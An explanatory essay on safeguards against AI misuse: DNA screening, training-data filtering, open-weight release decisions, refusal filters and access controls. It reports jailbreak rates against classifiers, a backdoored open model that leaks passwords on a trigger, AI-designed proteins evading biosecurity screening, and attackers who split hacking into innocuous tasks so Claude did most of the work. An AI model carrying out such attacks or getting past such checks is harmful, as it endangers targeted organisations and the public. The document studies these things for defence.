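A toxic molecule designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. Anderljung and Hazell argue that controls on chemical suppliers and materials probably matter more than controls on the AI model. Companies that make chemicals to order could screen requests for dangerous products and report suspicious customers to the police. These measures work whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

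Countries already restrict certain ingredients under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Brackmann and colleagues report that its members have destroyed more than 99 per cent of their declared stockpiles under inspection. The treaty on biological weapons has no comparable inspection system. Urbina and his co-authors warned that hundreds of companies around the world make chemicals to order with few checks on what customers request.

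In biology, the best place to check for misuse is often the company that makes the DNA. Researchers commonly design a gene on a computer and order the physical DNA from a supplier. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. Suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a close match, they can investigate the customer before deciding whether to fill the order.

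AI can weaken this check. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with rather different sequences can fold into similar shapes. Protein-design software might therefore rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles any in the database but the protein might still work. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this by using AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. The screening tools did not consistently catch them, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* explained.

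The researchers then worked with four DNA companies to repair the software, according to The Paraphrase Project. GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. The designs were computer predictions, as in the drug-discovery experiment, so it is unclear how many of the missed proteins would work, and an attacker would have to make and test them to find out.

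The repair is encouraging because the researchers found the weakness and distributed a fix before reporting it publicly. But better software makes no difference at suppliers that don't screen their orders, and a database of known threats is less useful against a protein that resembles none of them. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting the dangers of such future proteins a significant challenge.

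### Leaving hazardous data out

Developers of biological models can also try to prevent a dangerous capability from arising by leaving data out of training, as some developers of open-weight language models do. Evo 2, for example, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life by predicting the next letter in a sequence. Its developers excluded viruses that can infect human cells from its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predicting the sequences and properties of human viruses.

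The omission worked, but it also makes Evo 2 less useful to people developing vaccines or tracking new variants. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a model built for virology, says that biosafety concerns and technical difficulties have limited the use of such models in the field. Omitting data also gives weaker protection once a model's parameters are public, because a skilled user with the missing data may be able to train the model further on it.

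Developers have restricted protein models to different degrees. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and certain dangerous agents from its training data, while the public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, refuses some viral proteins. Protein Set Transformer is itself a model for studying viruses, so removing every virus would have left its team with nothing to study. The team kept its viral data and considered the risk low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in the training data infect humans.

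Leaving sensitive data out of a training set can fail altogether for chemical properties that vary along a scale. If toxicity rises steadily with some feature of a molecule's structure, a model trained only on mildly toxic examples can extend the trend to highly toxic ones. Campbell and colleagues found that omitting the sensitive part of a dataset did not prevent this kind of extrapolation. They propose keeping those entries but adding random errors to them, so that the model's average error is much larger in the sensitive region than elsewhere.

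The researchers tried two versions of the method. Changing the recorded measurements made predictions in the sensitive region more erratic. Replacing the molecules with similar ones also flattened the trend the model learned. Both effects appeared in artificial data and in a model of how readily real molecules dissolve in fat, but the researchers did not test the method on toxicity.

A toxicity predictor with deliberate errors could endanger the people it is meant to protect. A chemist looking for a medicine needs accurate warnings about the most poisonous molecules, but the errors would be largest for those molecules. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that accurate toxicity predictions help prevent accidental harm, so anyone using their method would have to check how it affects those predictions. They intend the method to hinder individuals and small groups, since a government could collect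 the original data again and train its own model.

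## GPT-2, open-weight models and the decision to release

A company that runs a drug-discovery model on its own servers can stop customers from changing what the model searches for. The company loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it or train it further, and the company cannot recall it.

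### What a developer gives up

Running an open-weight model requires enough hardware to hold its weights. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights in its largest version. At two bytes each, they fill about 3 gigabytes, so a laptop can run it. Some Chinese models of 2026 have more than 2 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, 2 trillion weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, which is most of the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. Few people own such a server, but many can afford to rent one for a day.

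*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open-weight models differ from hosted ones. More people can access them, and users can customise them more freely. Users can also run them on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. The developer can stop distributing the weights but cannot erase existing copies. It also does not see what people ask the model to do, unless a hosting company agrees to help.

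Publishing a model's weights therefore removes most of the developer's safeguards. Users can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and criminals will ignore a licence that forbids misuse. The inseparability claim is stronger for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because nobody screens out harmful requests before they reach the model.

### The four releases of GPT-2

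OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers usually published their models at once, but OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months.

| Date | Parameters (weights) | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
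| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The first edition of OpenAI's report on the release |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated edition of the report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote more reliably coherent text, so OpenAI planned to learn from each smaller version before releasing the next.

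These concerns followed a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, later joined OpenAI and helped write the GPT-2 report. The 2018 report argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. It urged researchers to assess the risk of misuse before publishing and to learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the software's maker before telling the public. It also suggested sharing some work only with selected groups.

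OpenAI gave four universities early access to the larger versions of GPT-2 under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so the largest version was only slightly more credible than the one below it. OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but considered this rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

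OpenAI's staff watched public forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse but no clear case of it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage and said the people involved showed little technical understanding. But monitoring public forums would not reveal what intelligence services or skilled criminals were doing, and the authors knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

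Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its results. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine *The Gradient*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with partly because everyone knew it existed. A student at the Technical University of Munich built his own version of GPT-2 but decided not to publish it. A group of students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that withholding the original would not stop others.

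The students' success shows that withholding GPT-2 could delay a capable imitator by only a few months. A delay can still be useful. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It is hard to tell how much of this the delay achieved, because GPT-2 was weak by later standards and might have caused little harm even if OpenAI had published everything in February.

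Staged release also depends on keeping the withheld files secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. Because the developer chooses who gets early access, outside testers may also soften their findings to keep it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

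### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues assess an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of hosted models and older tools. For example, an open model that explains a disease correctly adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They think OpenAI's question about GPT-2, whether people could misuse it, is the wrong one to ask about an open model, because people can misuse almost anything.

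Their framework has six steps, and an analyst starts by naming the threat and the people behind it. They illustrate the framework with two examples. One is hackers who use AI to find software flaws automatically, and the other is people who make sexual images of someone, often someone they know, without that person's consent.

The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. For years, hackers had used automated tools to find software flaws. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women by 2020. The third step is to describe existing defences. Software companies can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and arrange their systems so that one flaw does not expose everything. Social media companies can remove fake images, but not from private chats.

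The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make things worse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Hosted models offered only a limited advantage, because their developers could not easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a defender doing the same. There was plenty of evidence that open models made the problem of sexual images worse. People had adapted open image generators to depict particular individuals, and anyone could use the adapted versions without skill, but the developers of hosted generators could block such requests.

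The fifth step is to assess how easily people could defend against the added risk. In cybersecurity, defenders could also use AI to find flaws, and they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Image generators already ran on an iPhone, so nobody could stop their spread, but authorities could still pursue people who distributed the images or versions of the generators made to produce them. The last step is to state the assumptions. For cybersecurity, the authors assumed that defenders would keep their better access to tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance.

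"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws but considerable risk in non-consensual intimate imagery. It also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps in its framework for assessing added risk. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

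The framework does not weigh added risk against the benefits of release, as the paper acknowledges, and it cannot count threats that nobody has thought of. Its result also depends on which models the new one is compared with. Suppose five developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each compares its own model with the one before. Every release will appear to add little risk, even if the fifth model is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it might be slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially. That test was sensible for a single release, but someone also needs to compare each new model with a fixed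 starting point.

### How far open models lag

The comparison with hosted models depends on how far open models lag behind them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated a three-month lag in October 2025, but the difference is too small to show that open models are falling further behind.

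In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag in hacking ability for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on networks. One required 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

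From these results, AISI made an overall estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than the seven-month figure suggests, since it fell short of a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores are weaker evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

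Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a later estimate. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, a newer version of GLM, six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their results do not show that the lag has grown. The lag matters because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to repair their software.

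The lag may grow in 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, had missed its expected November release, and that new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and Z.ai has been working with Huawei on domestic chips.

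### Whether the cyber finding still holds

Open models are much more capable now than when Kapoor and colleagues called the added cyber risk low. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users as updates. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

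Skilled hackers have long worked backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, but GLM-5.3 cut the cost of this work, which previously took an expert. A Firefox fix doesn't protect users until they install it. The lower cost and this delay weaken the 2024 assumption that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers. Refusals did little to slow AISI's researchers, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were cheaper to run than the closed models they matched.

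The 2024 finding therefore probably no longer holds for automated flaw-finding. The size of the added risk is less clear, because neither Epoch AI's experiment nor AISI's tests compared criminals who have an open model with criminals who have only older tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, says that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons like this. The finding on sexual images still seems sound, since the old generators remain available and newer ones are better.

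### Training a model without the dangerous material

If users can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Some developers of biological models have left viral sequences out of their training data for this reason. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and other institutions tested the same idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters.

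The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. Most documents had none and went straight into the training set. A small language model trained to recognise dangerous content then examined the rest and removed what it classified as hazardous. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also trained a model on unfiltered text to measure the filter's effect.

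The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. This worked much less well on them than on models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

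The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, and a model connected to a search engine could find such information itself. The tests used written questions as a proxy for dangerous ability, and the models were small. A much larger model might infer some of what the filter removed, just as a toxicity predictor can extend a trend from mild poisons to strong ones. A government could also assemble far more than 300 million tokens.

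Filtering training data looks least useful for cybersecurity. A developer can remove most papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a good general assistant, but finding flaws in software depends on understanding software. A model trained without insecure code would be worse at repairing it.

### What governments have done

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and suitable for a wide range of tasks. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through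 deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The order defined these models by capability rather than use, which suits open models well because their safeguards are so easy to remove.

The order required developers to report on the most powerful models and asked the Commerce Department to study models with public weights. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised that "the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, but wanted the government to collect evidence, decide which signs of danger would matter, and act if they appeared. In January 2025 export officials exempted published weights from the diffusion rule, judging that the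 benefits outweighed the risks for the time being.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged American companies to publish open models. The American debate has since shifted towards Chinese open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had strong coding ability, low prices and few safeguards, alarmed national security officials in the summer of 2026. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) noted in August that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open models even though it keeps its own best models closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress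 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the training of the largest Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so they appear to exceed this threshold.

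China had mostly encouraged its companies to publish. But in July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to The Wire China (2026), the options included a ban on public release. On 16 October the government proposed requiring export licences for the weights of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. Accounts differ on whether the model must also have been trained on data that Beijing classes as important. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the limit on parameters and none above the limit on operations. The limit on operations is the same as the one in Biden's order.

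China's draft AI export controls do not cover weights that are already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that exports involving open-source AI could qualify for simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure and government systems. Commercial motives probably matter too, because one measure for the top ten models is how many people use them, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Access through websites and apps would remain unrestricted (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), so the rule would favour hosting models over publishing their weights. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

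### Benefits against a choice nobody can undo

Open models are already useful to many people. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report on why American companies choose them. In August 2026, open models accounted for 60 per cent of American usage, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. Most of those open models were Chinese, though OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. American hosted models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The report quotes Airbnb as saying that open models gave it "full flexibility", and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on one of Moonshot's.

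Open models help researchers, who can examine their internals and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that simulated online communities, including toxic comments that most hosted models would have refused to write. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. But weights alone do not reveal what a model was trained on, so studying the origins of its biases usually requires the training data as well.

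Openness can also help defenders. A security team can test its own network with an open model without sending confidential details to another company or losing access when a provider changes its rules. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions on Chinese models would keep American researchers from examining them while leaving them available to everyone else.

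Inspection has limits, though, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Security researchers at ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, and the altered model revealed a project's passwords when given a particular trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to verify where a file came from before testing how it behaves. Companies that run open models also have to supply the monitoring and filters that a hosted provider would normally handle.

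Release has these benefits, but it is permanent. A developer that waits six months to release a harmless model deprives people of six months of use, but it cannot correct the mistake if it publishes at once and the model turns out to be dangerous. This is a good reason to test before release, but it does not justify withholding every model. Delay has its own drawbacks, and it may achieve little if another developer is about to publish something equivalent.

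The decision to release a model's weights matters most when the model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, but checks at that point may come too late. Closed models come with account checks and monitoring, so an open model that only matches their abilities could still be the first version that criminals can use unobserved. It would be better to apply the most intensive checks when a model exceeds what is already available without safeguards. By that standard, most releases would need only modest testing, while a few would justify delaying release or offering the model only as a hosted service.

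## Sorting harmful requests from legitimate ones

A developer that offers a model only as a hosted service can examine each request before the model answers it. Researchers disagree about how much this can achieve. *AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

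Both are computer scientists at Princeton University who had worked on the marginal-risk framework for open models. Their comparison is a version of the inseparability claim, but their reason differs from Doctorow's. They argue that a model usually lacks the information it needs to recognise misuse, however well its developer has trained it.

### An ordinary email

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click. Nothing in that text is malicious. The harm comes from the linked page or the attachment, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would also stop people using it for marketing and much else.

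Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research which found that true but misleading social media posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit a few exceptions. Images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They treat memorised copyrighted text the same way. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as well, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They still think that many developers are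 right to refuse them all, because people lose much less when a model won't produce nudes than when it won't produce emails.

For most misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Such defences can be very effective. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences make the rest of society pay for misuse while developers profit from legitimate use.

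The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He argued that finding the best place takes judgement in each case, and that blanket statements for or against either approach do not help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call trained refusals useless. Their own treatment of intimate images supports O'Keefe. The model lacks the relevant context there too, but refusal is still worthwhile because mistaken refusals do little harm.

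The phishing example is also limited to a model writing an email. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude to register web domains, run a phishing platform imitating government organisations, send the messages and watch for victims. The requests behind such an operation contain far more evidence of its purpose than a single email, if someone examines them together.

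### Refusals and filters

A model's own refusals come from training. People or other models rate its answers to many requests, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, more likely. The model has only the text of the conversation and any accompanying files or search results. If a user claims to be a nurse, the model can assess whether the claim fits the question, but it can't check a register of nurses.

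A filter is a separate program that examines the request, the answer or both, and can block the answer before the user receives it. Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model. But the filter has almost the same information as the model, and it is often smaller and less capable because users don't want to wait for a second large model to check every sentence.

Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the filters to 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few conversations, the true increase could easily be a third higher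 or lower. The filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic also reported that they cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

A later version uses less computing power and flags fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the earlier system judged answers without the questions that had produced them, although some answers look harmless until they are read with the question. The new filter examines both together. A lightweight screen checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The screen can be allowed many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In one test version, the screen used about a third as much computing power as the accurate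 filter and passed on about 10 per cent of exchanges. The average computing power used was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 per cent of what running the accurate filter on everything would require. The final version reduced this much further by having the screen reuse numbers that the main model had already computed while writing its answer.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusal could be lower. Hired testers then spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons, and none succeeded. But skilled testers outside the paid programme had defeated the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

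These are the company's own figures, and they concern subjects that few customers ask about. A filter for hacking would have to handle many more legitimate requests, because programmers and security staff ask about software flaws every day.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about one flag in 530 is correct. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of legitimate requests, there would still be about 50 false alarms for each correct flag.

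A developer could automatically refuse all 5,000 flagged requests and accept the complaints. But this evidence would hardly justify suspending 5,000 customers or reporting them to the police, and staff who reviewed each flag would spend nearly all their time on innocent people.

An account's whole history contains more information than any one request. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all 10 harmful requests. The filter will probably flag that account 9 or 10 times. Innocent accounts will average half a flag each, and only about one in 6,000 will get five or more. If staff review accounts only after five flags, they will examine the harmful account and perhaps one or two innocent ones.

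Checking a user's history works this well only if the filter's mistakes fall on innocent users at random, but in practice they cluster. A virologist asks about viruses all day, so a filter that misjudges one of her questions will probably misjudge others, and she may look more suspicious than an attacker who asks few questions. History also doesn't help if ten people send one harmful request each.

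Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who review accounts for misuse can also take their time, whereas a filter has to give a result while the user waits. Reviewers may also have an actual attack to work from, such as a disinformation campaign on social media whose text matches an account's output. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor consider finding misuse afterwards a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model. But some harm may already have happened before the misuse is found, and the developer has to keep records of what its customers write.

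### An attack divided into ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack that was hard to recognise from single requests. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

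The attackers' software split each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network for flaws or testing whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, because security firms do the same work for clients who want to test their defences. The attackers also claimed to work for such firms. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in.

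According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human hacker could match. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified and notified organisations the attackers had targeted.

The campaign is good evidence that the parts of a harmful task can look innocent on their own, and some evidence that reviewing activity over time can catch what refusals miss. It is less reassuring about how quickly such review works, since the attackers had broken into several networks before they were detected. The report does not explain how the detection worked or how long the group had been active by then. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

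By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated since the previous December, from state agencies to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill. This is another reason to look at whole accounts, because nobody can tell from a single request how someone has organised an operation.

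The 832 accounts can't be used to estimate what share of misuse Anthropic stops. Anthropic acknowledges that they are only the cases with enough detail to study, and nobody knows how many malicious accounts its staff missed. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for outsiders to judge how well monitoring worked. Anderljung and Hazell argue for some secrecy because detection works better when its targets don't know the method. Developers could still publish how many accounts they ban by mistake and how long malicious ones last, since neither number would help an attacker much.

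### Checking who is asking

The attackers' claim to work for security firms was false, but Claude had no way to check it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Evžen Wybitul, 2025) proposes that developers check such claims themselves. Its example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone who wanted to alter a virus to escape immunity. Both could ask the question in the same words, and anything else they type may be invented.

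Under his design, a developer and experts in the field would divide sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and set a check that users must pass for each one. In biology, anyone could read basic material. Users would have to prove their identity to get protocols for gene editing, and hold a biosafety certificate to get an answer about viral surface proteins. As the model wrote an answer, a classifier would determine its category and the system would look up whether the user had passed the check. If the user hadn't, the system could refuse and explain which check was missing. If the classifier was unsure, the system could allow the answer but log it for review. Identity services already sell the simplest check for less than $2 per user.

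Developers could adapt existing filters to build the classifier. Wybitul also suggests a more ambitious method, in which developers would train the model to keep its knowledge of virology in a separate module. Whenever the module switched on, the system would check whether the user had permission. An attacker who found a way to keep the module off would also lose access to the knowledge in it.

Wybitul did not build or test either version, so there is no evidence yet of how many attackers the scheme would stop. He estimated only the inconvenience to users, by searching the topics of a million Claude conversations for words related to pathogens. Such conversations made up 0.85 per cent of the total, so even a badly designed system that required verification for all of them would leave more than 99 per cent of conversations unaffected.

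A filter that flags a small percentage of exchanges overall can still seriously burden specialists. If half of the exchanges that Anthropic's 2026 filter flagged came from this 0.85 per cent, the filter would be flagging about 3 per cent of that group, roughly 60 times the overall rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and measure slightly different things, but it shows why a biologist and a typical customer could reasonably disagree about whether a filter refuses too much.

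The verification scheme is easiest to defend for requests the developer would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can prove who they are or accept the refusal they would have received anyway, and security suffers only if attackers can pass the check. The scheme is harder to defend for questions that models now answer freely, because although it would make it more difficult to assemble a dangerous plan from innocent-looking parts, it would inconvenience every legitimate user who asks them.

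Credentials also have limits. Some countries do not issue the relevant certificates, so their researchers could lose access unless the developer approved them individually. A record linking real names to sensitive questions would be attractive to governments and thieves. Attackers can also steal access. Anthropic described criminals who used a stolen access key for its service for about three weeks to attack further organisations. And a certificate of training does not show that its holder means well. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who would have passed almost any professional check. He died before any trial.

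*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for hacking. Classifiers would detect requests for abilities that serve both attack and defence, and only authorised researchers would receive full answers. Finer tiers of access would depend on how likely misuse was and how much damage it could do. The paper also suggests restricting a general model to particular defensive functions, so that a security team would not also get the model's knowledge of biology. Anthropic later limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to vetted users for comparable reasons.

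### Weighing misuse against use

None of these safeguards separates harmful from legitimate requests perfectly, so a developer has to decide how much legitimate use to give up. Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for this Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

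If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. The filter in the earlier example catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones, and a refusal blocks either kind completely, so its Targetedness Ratio is 190. Because there are 100,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one, the filter is worthwhile only if the average harmful request does more than about 530 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good.

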